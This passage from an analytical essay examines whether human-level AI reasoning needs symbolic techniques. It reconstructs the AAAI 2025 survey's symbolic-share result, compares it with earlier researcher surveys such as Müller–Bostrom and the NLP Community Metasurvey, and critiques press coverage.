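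Marcus reports that the code has 486 branches, describes how deeply they nest, and calls the code "a mess". The number and nesting of the branches measure complexity, but they don't show whether the branches carry out any of the system's reasoning. Branches used to diagnose why a program crashes would be part of that reasoning, unlike branches used to format a message.

A much smaller agent, mini-SWE-agent, offers a rough test of how much the code around the model contributes. It comes from the team that made SWE-bench, a standard collection of real software bugs, and its core is about a hundred lines of Python. It does little more than pass the model's commands to the computer and return the output. With leading models from late 2025, it fixed more than 70% of the 500 bugs in the benchmark's best-known version. A product like Claude Code needs its extra thousands of lines for other reasons,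 and some of them may improve its results, but most of its ability to fix bugs can't come from those lines.

Mini-SWE-agent still has the command line, however, which gives it access to compilers, search tools and test programs. Marcus has a better argument here. He writes that when a model calls code, it is using symbolic AI for an important part of the work. An agent that writes a function, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again gets exact information from a symbolic program in each round, much as AlphaProof does from Lean.

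People use symbolic tools too. Programmers run tests and accountants use spreadsheets. We usually credit people with deciding to use a tool and understanding its output, and hardly anyone would describe a compiler as part of a programmer's reasoning. Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenge this view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember, and argue that his notebook is part of his memory because he relies on it as others rely on their brains. By that argument, a compiler might be part of a programmer's reasoning. Either way, someone who counts a Python interpreter as a symbolic component of an AI system should also count it for the human in the comparison, and then "human-level reasoning" already includes some symbolic technique.

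### The same model with and without tools

How much a tool adds depends on what the task demands. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that separates the demands of reasoning from those of arithmetic. The researchers gave school word problems to Codex, then the name of an OpenAI model for writing code. The model either reasoned in English and did the arithmetic itself, or wrote a short program that a Python interpreter ran to compute the answer. The researchers then replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones, leaving the reasoning unchanged.

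When the model wrote out its steps in English, its accuracy fell from 65.6% on the original problems to 23.1% on the versions with larger numbers. With the interpreter, it fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. In 16 of 25 sampled failures on the larger numbers, the model had written nearly the same reasoning as before, so the errors were mostly in the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues also had the model write programs and work out the results itself, without running them. It then solved 23.2% of the original problems, which means that the improvement came from the interpreter rather than the format of the reasoning.

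Companies have published similar comparisons for stronger models. OpenAI published one in April 2025 for o4-mini on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. xAI published one that July for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. Marcus describes a graph of the Grok results as one of the most vindicating things imaginable.

| Model and test | Without tools | With tools | Tools |
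|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, school problems | 65.6% | 72.0% | Python |
| Codex, same problems with large numbers | 23.1% | 61.2% | Python |
| o4-mini, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% | Python |
| Grok 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 25.4% | 38.6% | Python and web search |

The Grok comparison is the weakest evidence of the four for symbolic reasoning, because web search can raise a model's score by letting it look up facts it never learned. The o4-mini comparison uses the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can sometimes find the answer by trying all the possibilities, which isn't the reasoning the contest is meant to test. Even without tools, o4-mini scored 92.7%, well above what most strong students achieve.

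Tools help most when a task needs many exact operations, as when Koplow and colleagues had models from 2026 perform thousands of small checks. On ordinary school problems, the gain was about six points, even for a model from 2022. A respondent thinking of long computations will therefore consider symbolic tools nearly indispensable, while one thinking of a typical human problem may consider them only modestly useful.

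### Guarantees and what they cost

None of these comparisons measures whether a system is reliable enough for uses such as braking, where being right 99.5% of the time is a failure. In October 2026, researchers at a workshop of the CNRS, France's national research centre, discussed where symbolic components are still worth having now that neural models are so strong. Marra and colleagues, who wrote up the conclusions, don't claim that reasoning requires such components. They note that symbolic tools are already central to how companies build frontier models, both as tools during use and as a source of training data, and they wanted to know where else symbols could help.

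One reason to combine learned models with symbolic tools is efficiency. Many organisations use a huge general model for tasks that a simpler program could handle. Marra and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a network can be smaller if engineers write what they already know as rules, because it then has less to learn. They also mention solvers that handle logical problems with millions of variables. No person can do that, so the example supports using symbolic tools to exceed human reasoning, but it doesn't show whether they are needed to match it.

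Their case for constraints is stronger. Suppose engineers want a self-driving car never to exceed the speed limit. They can subtract points during training whenever it speeds, and the car will learn to speed rarely. But it may still speed if doing so earns enough points in other ways, and its behavior on roads it hasn't seen is uncertain. Alternatively, engineers can place a program called a shield between the network and the engine to reject any command that would break the limit. The shield can also operate during training, which matters when a machine learns by trial and error around people.

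Certification extends the idea to any output a system produces. Testing a model before release shows only how it behaved on the tests, whereas a symbolic layer can check each output against a formal specification while the system runs. Regulators might reasonably prefer such ongoing checks. If a full check is impractical, engineers can bound the probability of error or certify only some of the parts. Nobody yet knows in general when guarantees about the parts imply a guarantee about the whole, which is a problem for systems like Claude Code.

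All these guarantees depend on the network assigning the right symbols to its inputs. The shield enforces the correct speed limit only if the network has read the sign correctly. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because the action is the same in both cases, the network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights and still obey every rule in training. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians labeled as red lights.

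The other major drawback is the amount of computation required. In a common design, the network assigns a probability to each symbol, and the system then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy the rules. With 30 symbols that can each be true or false, there are more than a billion combinations, and each new symbol doubles the number. Some methods avoid listing them all, but no fast general method is known for the exact calculation. Training may also have to repeat it for every example. Approximations are faster but weaken the guarantee.

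Marra and colleagues argue, against a common objection, that a symbolic part can take part in a network's training even though it moves in discrete steps. The symbolic part can stay fixed while the network learns. One method runs the solver a second time on slightly altered predictions and uses the difference between the two answers to decide which way to shift the network's weights. This works with solvers that weren't designed for the purpose, but it requires running them more often.

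A rule can also be mistaken or too strict, in which case the shield will enforce it every time and make a good model worse.

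## The AAAI survey question on the minimal symbolic share

The AAAI asked researchers to give a single figure for the minimum share of symbolic AI that human-level reasoning needs. This was one of many questions in a survey that accompanied a report on the future of AI. The share seems to depend on the task, however, since a Python interpreter helps a model a little with school arithmetic and enormously with two thousand exact checks.

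### The panel and the survey

Francesca Rossi of IBM, the AAAI's president at the time, invited 24 experienced researchers to describe where AI research stood and where it was heading. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly in monthly online calls, and met for one full day in January 2025. Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes the AAAI's description of the project, which counts 25 researchers because it includes Rossi, plus 15 people who helped with single chapters. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) notes that Rossi announced the report at the AAAI's conference that year. The AAAI report has 17 chapters, on topics from reasoning to geopolitics.

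Rossi also wanted the opinion of the entire AAAI community, so the association's staff prepared and sent out a survey, which 475 people answered. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About 20% were students. Respondents were mostly from North America (53%), Asia (20%) and Europe (19%), and the great majority listed AI as one of their main fields.

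Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55%, or about 262 people, answered those on reasoning. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment). Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, gives 36% for the questions on how the public sees AI. The percentages in the chapters on AI agents and on ethics are consistent with totals of about 167 and 160 people, each roughly a third of the sample.

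The reasoning chapter's three chairs, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, are known mainly for work on constraint solving, search and planning. They report that 61.8% of respondents estimated "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning" at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% put it at 25% or below.

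The headline result, that 61.8% gave an answer of at least 50%, appears to rest on the answers of 162 people, about a third of the 475 who took the survey. The chairs call these figures percentages of "survey participants", but no whole number of people out of 475 gives 61.8%, since 293 would be 61.7% and 294 would be 61.9%. With a total of 262, groups of 162, 65 and 100 people give exactly the three published percentages. No other total between 255 and 270 can produce all three.

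### Reconstructing the answers

The percentages 61.8 and 38.2 add up to 100, so none of the 262 respondents gave an estimate between 25% and 50%. If they had been free to write any number, some would surely have written 30%, 40% or "a third", so the survey most likely offered only five answers: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

This is an inference, because the report's table of contents lists no appendix with the questionnaire and the chairs don't mention the options. But it fits the rest of the survey, in which most questions had ready-made answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", a scale from 1 to 7, or a list of statements to tick.

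Another possible explanation is that the chairs mistakenly wrote "25% or below" when they meant everyone below 50%. The survey summaries contain at least one other possible slip. Brooks reports that 59% of respondents wanted a public repository of predictions about AI, made up of 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed, but those figures add up to 69%. Still, explaining the gap requires preset options, not a mistake of this kind.

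Subtracting the 24.8% from the 61.8% shows how many people were in the middle:

| Minimal symbolic share | People (of 262) | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or below | 100 | 38.2% |
| At least 50% but below 75% | 97 | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 65 | 24.8% |

If the options did come in steps of 25, all 97 people in the middle row chose 50%. The median answer is then 50%, because 38.2% of people chose less and 24.8% chose more. This was also the most common answer, unless almost everyone in the first row chose the same option.

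The mean is less certain, because the chairs don't say how many people chose 0% rather than 25%, or 100% rather than 75%. It is lowest if all 100 people in the first row chose 0% and all 65 in the last row chose 75%:

(100 × 0 + 97 × 50 + 65 × 75) / 262 = 37.1

It is highest if they chose 25% and 100%:

(100 × 25 + 97 × 50 + 65 × 100) / 262 = 52.9

So the mean lies somewhere between about 37% and 53%, and "most researchers say at least half" is compatible with an average below half.

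An average below half is more likely. If everyone in the first row chose 25% and everyone in the last chose 75%, the mean would be 46.7%. Each person who chose 100% instead of 75% raises the total by 25 points, and each person who chose 0% instead of 25% lowers it by the same amount. For the mean to reach 50%, the people who chose 100% would have to outnumber those who chose 0% by at least 35. More than half of the people in the last row would then have said that human-level reasoning requires symbolic techniques and nothing else. Hardly anybody in the literature defends that view, and even Marcus wants to combine symbols with networks.

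These figures assume that the answer options went up in steps of 25 percentage points. If the options were ranges such as "50% to 74%", or if people could enter any number and nobody chose one between 25% and 50%, the mean could be between 37% and about 62%. If the chairs also used "25% or below" loosely to cover everyone under 50%, the mean could be as high as 72%.

Because the answer options were in steps of 25 percentage points, one could also report the same answers the other way round. The first two rows together contain 197 people, so 75.2% put the minimum at 50% or less. A headline saying that three quarters of researchers think reasoning needs to be at most half symbolic would have the same basis as the headlines that did appear. It would be misleading, though, because people were estimating a minimum and may have expected a good system to contain more.

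The published figures also omit the share of respondents who answered 0%, the number most relevant to whether human-level reasoning requires symbolic AI at all. The chairs grouped these respondents with those who answered 25%, even though anyone who answered above 0% thinks symbolic techniques are indispensable. The share of respondents who saw some symbolic requirement could therefore be anywhere between 61.8% and 100%.

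### The other answers about reasoning

The same people also ticked the properties that a process must have before one can call it reasoning:

| Property | Ticked by |
|---|---|
| Knowledge can be incorporated | 77.5% |
| Explanations can be provided | 72.5% |
| Involves multiple steps to arrive at a conclusion | 56.9% |
| Guaranteed correctness of results | 37.4% |
| A formal system and solver is used | 23.7% |

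In addition, 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves a search process.

It seems strange that 61.8% wanted human-level reasoning to be at least half symbolic while only 23.7% thought that reasoning requires a formal system and a solver, the most obviously symbolic item on the list. If all 262 people answered both questions, about 162 gave an estimate of 50% or more and about 62 ticked the solver, so at least 100 of the 162 did not consider a formal system and solver necessary for reasoning. By the same calculation, at least 64 of the 162 did not require guaranteed correctness, and at least 45 did not agree that reasoning involves search.

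Their answers can still be consistent, because the list of properties was about what counts as reasoning at all, while the percentage was about what it takes to reason as well as people do. A child who sees a wet street and concludes that it has rained is reasoning without a solver. Someone can accept that and still believe a machine will need symbolic parts to reason at human level across a broad range of problems.

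Symbolic techniques also include rules, knowledge bases and planners, not just solvers. The two properties that respondents ticked most often, incorporating knowledge and providing explanations, are ones that advocates of symbolic AI usually list among its strengths. A respondent thinking of Cyc's axioms could consistently tick both, leave the solver unticked and answer 50%. So could a respondent thinking of an LLM that runs Python. The same answer can therefore reflect very different views, which limits what we can conclude from the 61.8%.

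It would be a real contradiction to say that all reasoning requires a formal system and solver and then put the symbolic share at 0%. Some respondents may have given both answers, but we can't tell from the published totals.

The chairs attribute the low figures for guarantees and solvers to the recent focus on plausible reasoning, probably because of generative AI, and suggest that researchers may need to do more to explain the successes of formal methods. The chapter also lists as an open question how far symbolic reasoning will be necessary or sufficient to overcome the limitations of LLMs, so the panel did not treat the respondents' opinion, the 61.8%, as settling the matter.

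One result does show broad support for combining the two traditions. On a scale from 1 to 7, 76.9% of respondents rated the importance of integrating learning and reasoning approaches at 6 or 7. That is 15 percentage points more than gave a symbolic share of at least 50%, so a good many people who wanted no more than a quarter of the techniques to be symbolic must also have considered integration very important. These views are compatible because a small component can be essential, as brakes are to a car. The importance rating is arguably better evidence of what researchers want than the answers about symbolic share, because it doesn't require anybody to measure a share.

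Even so, the integration question doesn't measure support for symbolic AI alone. The chairs interpret the result as interest in the logical and probabilistic models that researchers developed before large pre-trained models. Probabilistic models represent how likely one event is given others, and a respondent might have wanted to combine these with neural networks without being very interested in logical models.

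Elsewhere in the survey, enthusiasm for new kinds of neural network was at least as strong. Of those who answered the questions on factual accuracy, 73% rated research on new neural architectures as important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. For trustworthiness, 77% gave new neural architectures one of these two ratings, compared with 61% for replacing networks with models that people can understand. These respondents were not necessarily the people who answered the questions on reasoning, but the figures don't suggest that the field had given up on learned systems and wanted to return to rules.

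Directly after the estimate, the chairs express a reservation about using human-level reasoning as the standard. They wonder how far researchers realise that formal methods already display "decidedly superhuman" reasoning in science, mathematics, engineering and AI safety, and that those applications need it. If researchers want symbolic AI for this superhuman reasoning, it matters little whether a learned system could match an ordinary person without it.

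The respondents seem to have cared more about human-level reasoning. Forty-seven percent considered a focus on it essential for AI research, and another 41.6% considered it valuable. Support for domain-specific reasoning was similar, with 42.8% calling it essential and 49.6% valuable.

Hoos and Kambhampati returned to the subject in a video discussion with Rossi in January 2026. They talked about how to define reasoning, how planning techniques and model training work, what guarantees are possible, and why AI models shouldn't imitate human reasoning (Smith, 2026, *AAAI presidential panel*). The last topic fits the reservation in their chapter, so two of the three people who published the estimate seem to have doubts about the goal it refers to.

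### The separate question about scaling

The survey's best-known result comes from its part on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. In that part, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes this wording, along with the result that 77% gave priority to systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI.

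The scaling question is about how likely scaling is to produce AGI, while the symbolic share question is about the minimum share of symbolic AI needed for human-level reasoning, which is only part of general intelligence. The most important difference is that the scaling question doesn't mention symbols. A person may doubt that scaling will work because current systems don't learn continuously, lack a body or have the wrong neural architecture, and adding a logic engine isn't the obvious fix for any of these problems.

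Fortune (2025) reports Yann LeCun's view that making LLMs bigger will not be enough to reach human-level AI, and then presents the 76% as showing that most academics in the field agree. But LeCun does not advocate symbolic AI. A *Nature* article republished in Scientific American reports that he has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, who also doubts that LLMs are the way forward, told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake". Both would presumably have sided with the 76% on scaling and with the 38.2% on symbols.

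The opposite combination is possible too. By late 2024, current AI approaches included models that call a code interpreter. Someone who counts the interpreter as symbolic could think that human-level reasoning needs a symbolic share of 25% or even 50%, that existing systems already have that share, and that they only need to be scaled up.

A third figure suggests that some respondents thought along these lines. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient for AGI. If the same people answered this question and the one about scaling, at least 8% considered neural networks alone insufficient but did not call scaling current approaches unlikely to succeed. They may have been undecided about scaling, or they may have thought that current approaches already included more than neural networks.

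O'Donovan and colleagues distinguish surveys that ask researchers for forecasts from surveys that ask them to reflect on their own field, and they place the AAAI's survey in the second category. That description suits a question such as whether public perceptions of AI match reality, but it suits the two results here much less well. Estimating how likely a route is to produce AGI is forecasting, and so, in effect, is estimating the minimum amount of symbolic technique that a machine that has not been built yet will need.

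The AAAI treated AGI and reasoning as separate subjects. It held a video discussion on AGI in December 2025 and one on reasoning a month later, although Hoos took part in both.

### Press accounts and later citations

Journalists often combined the two questions. The most influential example is probably the feature that *Nature* published in November 2025 and *Scientific American* reprinted. It opens with the question of whether computers will ever match or surpass human-level intelligence. According to the article, when the AAAI asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough for this, "the vast majority said no", and most said the systems would need "a heavy dose" of symbolic AI.

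"The vast majority" is a fair description of 84%, if that is the figure behind it, and a symbolic share of at least half is certainly a heavy dose. But the word "instead" makes answers to two separate questions read as a single train of thought. The estimate of the symbolic share concerned reasoning, and only about 262 people took that part of the survey. Nobody has published how many of the people who thought neural networks insufficient also wanted a large symbolic share. The article doesn't mention the 38.2% who put the minimum at a quarter or less.

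The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the figures for scaling and for symbols separately. It calls the figure for symbols "a strong consensus", which is hard to reconcile with an answer that more than a third of respondents rejected. Two other results in the article come closer to a consensus: 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, and 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms are in place.

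RTInsights changes the meaning in a subtler way. Its article says that more than 60% support the idea that human-level reasoning requires a blend of neural networks and symbolic AI. But that figure leaves out people who answered 25%, who also believe in a blend, and includes people who answered 100%, who don't. The share who chose an answer between the two extremes, and so believe in a blend, could be much higher than 61.8% or somewhat lower. A survey question about whether a blend is required would have been easier to interpret.

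Reports on the scaling result were even less precise. *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, by Landymore, describes the 76% as the "vast majority", the phrase *Nature* later used for the question about neural networks. Its headline calls the investment a dead end, which is stronger than the survey's "unlikely". TechSpot reworded the question as whether adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. The survey's phrase, "current AI approaches", is broader because it can include new ways of training models to reason and giving them tools.

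Gizmodo gives the result as "76% of 475 respondents", which would be 361 people. The real number is almost certainly smaller, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. If the questions on AGI attracted between 31% and 55% of the sample, the range for the topics with a published figure, then roughly 110 to 200 people doubted that scaling would work. Journalists are only partly responsible for this confusion, because the AAAI report's own chapters use "the AAAI community" and "survey participants" to mean the people who answered one part.

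Rossi, who was in charge of the survey, argues in an interview with Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, that making models bigger won't be enough. Rossi suggests having a language model generate an answer and a symbolic component check whether it makes logical sense. IBM backs neurosymbolic AI as a path to AGI, so Rossi is not a neutral interpreter of the survey, though the proposal closely resembles how AlphaProof works with Lean. The proposal also shows that the percentage is a poor guide to a system's design, because this system is half symbolic by number of components even though the checker might do only a tiny fraction of the computation.

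*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) has since cited the 61.8% estimate as a finding about the "AI community". It uses the figure to support its argument that more human-like automated reasoning requires a large body of curated knowledge that people can inspect and verify. The paper proposes such a resource, somewhat in the spirit of Cyc.

The survey adds little to the good arguments for curated knowledge, such as the need for exact and transparent rules when a program calculates income tax. Its question was about symbolic techniques, many of which contain almost no knowledge of the world. A respondent who answered 50% with search programs and proof checkers in mind is counted in the 61.8%, but could still agree with Sutton that writing down what people know is a waste of time.

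## Other surveys and forecasts about the route to human-level AI

The AAAI (2025) asked researchers for an unusual number, whereas other surveys on the route to human-level AI had respondents choose approaches from a list, or agree or disagree with a statement. A forecasting website has also collected probabilities. The results of these other surveys and forecasts range from 21.3% support for logic-based systems to a median forecast of 95% for deep learning. Much of the difference between these figures and the AAAI's 61.8% comes from the questions rather than from disagreement among researchers.

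### Two early conference polls

In March 2009, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence, took a survey by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel. Eleven were academics (six of them PhD students), and all but four of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. Most questions were about dates, but one was about the software paradigm behind the first AGIs. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists eight options: a large hand-coded knowledge base, uncertain logic, probability theory, formal neural networks, evolutionary learning, nonlinear dynamical systems, mathematical theory, and an integrative design combining several of these. At least two are symbolic: the knowledge base, which describes something like Cyc, and uncertain logic, which extends logical rules to statements that are only probably true.

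*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that a majority favoured an integrative approach over one centred on a single technique. A magazine article from the previous year, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), reports that no specific technique had strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory had the most support.

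A majority of 21 people can be as few as 11. AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will come. They may also have been unusually inclined to favor systems that combine approaches, since Ben Goertzel, who helped found the conference series, was developing such a system, OpenCog. An integrative design doesn't have to contain symbols, so someone who wanted to train neural networks by evolution could have chosen it too.

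Several respondents wanted funders to spread modest sums over many groups, because well-funded projects based on a single paradigm had failed before. They cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which relied on logic programming.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports an informal poll at another conference, held in January 2011 by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Participants chose one of three answers to how similar the first human-level machine intelligence would be to the human brain. Of the 32 who answered, 8 expected something extremely close to biology, such as a brain copied into a computer. Another 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected a completely artificial one, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird.

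If all three answers had been equally popular, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time, so the poll shows no clear favourite. It is also weak evidence about symbolic AI, because an LLM could count as inspired by biology, since its units loosely resemble neurons, or as completely artificial. The poll did not offer a combination as an option, although that had been the most popular answer two years before.

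### A list of seventeen approaches

A larger survey followed in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had respondents imagine a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked which research approaches "might contribute the most to the development of" such a machine. People could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked:

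| Option | Ticked by |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Methods from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Completely unknown methods | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Other methods that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
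| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

Almost twice as many respondents chose neural networks as chose logic-based systems, 67 against 36 if 169 people answered, a total that fits nearly all the percentages. The comparison is fair because the same people answered the same question about both. More than the fifth who chose logic-based systems may have seen a place for symbols, because some of the best-known integrated cognitive architectures, such as Soar, which Allen Newell helped to create, are also largely symbolic. These architectures combine memory, perception, reasoning and action in one design. Based on the published totals, between 42% and 63% of respondents chose at least one of the two options. The lower figure assumes that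 everyone who chose logic-based systems also chose integrated architectures, and the higher assumes that nobody chose both.

Müller and Bostrom describe the options on their list as an eclectic mix and "not of much significance". They put the question first to make people think about what a human-level machine would involve before estimating when it would arrive. They also wanted to know whether people who favoured a particular approach expected a different date. They found no relevant correlation, so even at the start of the deep learning boom, those who believed in neural networks did not expect human-level machines noticeably sooner than those who believed in logic.

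About 30 people ticked the option that no method will ever contribute, but only seven chose "never" when asked by what year such a machine would have a 50% chance of existing. Perhaps many of the others meant that no single method would be enough. The 2.6% figure for Bayesian nets, a type of probabilistic model, is probably a misprint, since no whole number of people out of 169 or 170 gives that percentage. A figure of 26.0%, or 44 people out of 169, would fit, and would be more consistent with the relative popularity of probability theory in 2009.

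Of the 549 people invited, 170 responded. They came from four groups. Two were made up of participants in conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and together they supplied 115 of the responses. The other respondents were 26 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of all the respondents, 107 were computer scientists and 20 were philosophers, according to the results page on PT-AI, the website of Müller's conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI. The groups mostly agreed about approaches, except on whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain in software. In the AGI conference group, 46% ticked it, while none of the most cited authors did.

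### The NLP Community Metasurvey

None of these surveys asked whether anything symbolic was necessary. A survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language, came much closer to asking this in May and June 2022. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 480 people completed the survey, but the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that condition.

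Respondents read a statement and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The organisers offered no neutral answer because they wanted people to take a side even if they leaned only slightly. Those who didn't take a side could answer that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. The percentages exclude these answers.

At the end of each section, respondents also predicted what percentage of the target group would agree with each statement. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints.

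| Statement, in short | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough for any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Discrete representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some | 50% | 38% |
| Strong inductive biases designed by experts will be necessary for some | 51% | 37% |
| A top-five system of 2030 will clearly draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 42% |
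| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | 58% |

The full scaling statement is about "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques", given whatever data and computing power could exist this century. This is a strong form of Sutton's bitter lesson, and it goes further than anything Sutton wrote in one respect, because it rules out the need for new learning methods.

The linguistic statement is about all-purpose representations based on linguistic theory, such as word senses, syntax trees or graphs of meaning. These are symbolic in that they are discrete structures, though a neural network could learn to produce them.

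An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations to others before it sees the data. For example, a designer who makes Marcus's copying network treat every digit the same way gives it a strong inductive bias. The statement lists three examples of such biases: symbolic systems, universal grammar (Chomsky's idea that people are born with the basic principles of language) and basic operations inspired by human cognition. A respondent could therefore agree because they accept universal grammar, even if they think symbolic systems matter little. Still, this statement is the closest in the survey to the question of whether built-in symbols are needed.

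The statements differ in strength, which matters when comparing the percentages. Agreeing about scaling requires believing that existing techniques will handle *every* important problem, while agreeing about linguistic structure or inductive biases only requires believing that they will be necessary for *one*. Someone who thinks that translating legal contracts will need a formal grammar, and that LLMs will handle everything else, should reject the statement about scaling and may accept the one about linguistic structure.

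At least about 32% of respondents agreed with neither the scaling statement nor the one about expert biases, since that is the share left if nobody agreed with both. Some of them may have wanted linguistic structure, and others may have expected new learning methods, as LeCun and Sutton do. So the 83% who rejected the scaling statement can't all be counted as supporters of symbolic AI.

Michael and colleagues found that respondents' answers to different questions were somewhat related. They measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). People who considered linguistic structure necessary were more likely to think that the field focused too much on scale (+0.34) and less likely to think that a model trained only on text could understand language (−0.38). But these correlations are moderate at best. The combination of opinions that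 best separated respondents resembled a dispute for and against scaling, but it accounted for only 11.7% of the variation, so dividing researchers into two camps would misjudge most of them.

The strongest correlation across the survey's sections was between the complaint about scaling and the view that private firms have too much influence (+0.43). Some respondents may therefore oppose scaling because only rich companies can afford it. That would be a reason to want a different route to capable AI, but it wouldn't make one necessary.

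### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Respondents predicted that scaling would be the most popular of the three views about what NLP problems require, with 47% agreeing, ahead of linguistic structure and expert biases. It was by far the least popular. Actual agreement was 30 points lower than predicted, the largest gap between prediction and opinion in the survey. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community had accepted the bitter lesson much less than it thought.

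Another explanation is that respondents who didn't know what their colleagues thought may have guessed near 50%, which would make unpopular views look more popular than they are and popular views less so. This could account for much of the error about scaling (17% guessed as 47%) and for the error about whether the field focuses too much on it (72% guessed as 58%). It can't explain why respondents guessed 38% on linguistic structure, where opinion was evenly split, or 42% for a view about linguistics and cognitive science that 61% held. On these questions, respondents thought the field was less friendly to theory than it was.

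Michael and colleagues also considered whether the predictions were accurate but the sample was unrepresentative. Respondents were predicting the opinion of all 6,323 active authors, but 73% of respondents were academics, and enthusiasm for scaling is associated with industry. For 47% of the whole group to agree with the scaling statement, about 49% of nonrespondents would have to agree, nearly three times the rate among respondents. That is possible, but only if believers in scaling were far more likely than others to ignore the survey.

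The sample matters more for linguistic structure, because women and men differed a lot. Of the women, 65% considered it necessary, compared with 42% of the men. The men's figure is close to the predicted 38%, so what respondents took for the opinion of the field looked more like the opinion of its men. (The difference on expert biases, 62% against 49%, was too small to be statistically significant in this sample.)

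More confident respondents were not more accurate. The 5% who felt completely confident about their predictions were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who felt only slightly confident.

A mistaken impression of consensus can affect research. Someone who believes that nearly half the field expects scaling to solve everything may avoid working on structured representations for fear of hostile reviewers, or may devote pages to defending a view that half the reviewers share. The impression may also affect survey answers, because Michael and colleagues suggest that people sometimes agree or disagree to show where they stand relative to what they think is the prevailing view. If so, some of the 83% may have rejected the scaling statement more firmly because they thought it was becoming dominant.

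The organisers knew their wording could provoke such reactions. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the team, a reader complained that the statements switched between "will", "is likely" and "plausible", making them hard to compare. The reply was that people who tested early versions had pushed the team towards statements that seemed controversial. The three statements about what NLP problems require all use "will be", so the complaint applies less to them than to most of the others.

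The Decoder's article *Where AI researchers agree* reports the 17% and the 72%, but none of the predictions about linguistic structure or expert biases. It also introduces the results through the debate over whether scaling leads to AGI, although the scaling statement was about practical language problems. Its readers would learn that few researchers believed in scaling alone, but not that researchers were evenly divided about the symbolic alternatives.

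### Scaling again, three years later

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, a similar share to the 83% who rejected the scaling statement in 2022. This could suggest that researchers' doubts barely changed between the two surveys, despite the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

That reading is too simple, because the two surveys covered different goals and different techniques. Solving any important NLP problem is a narrower goal than AGI. In mid-2022, "established existing techniques" meant, roughly, bigger versions of GPT-3, while "current AI approaches" by the time of the AAAI survey included models trained to reason in steps and to run code. A researcher who had doubted that the 2022 techniques would solve any important NLP problem could have come to expect it and still be among the AAAI's 76%. The surveyed populations also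 differ, since the AAAI's respondents were not necessarily NLP authors.

The two results do support a weaker conclusion, since neither survey found that most respondents believed enlarging the systems of the time would be enough. The press treated this as news in 2025, but the Metasurvey had found much the same attitude in 2022, when researchers underestimated how common it was.

### Forecasts about deep learning

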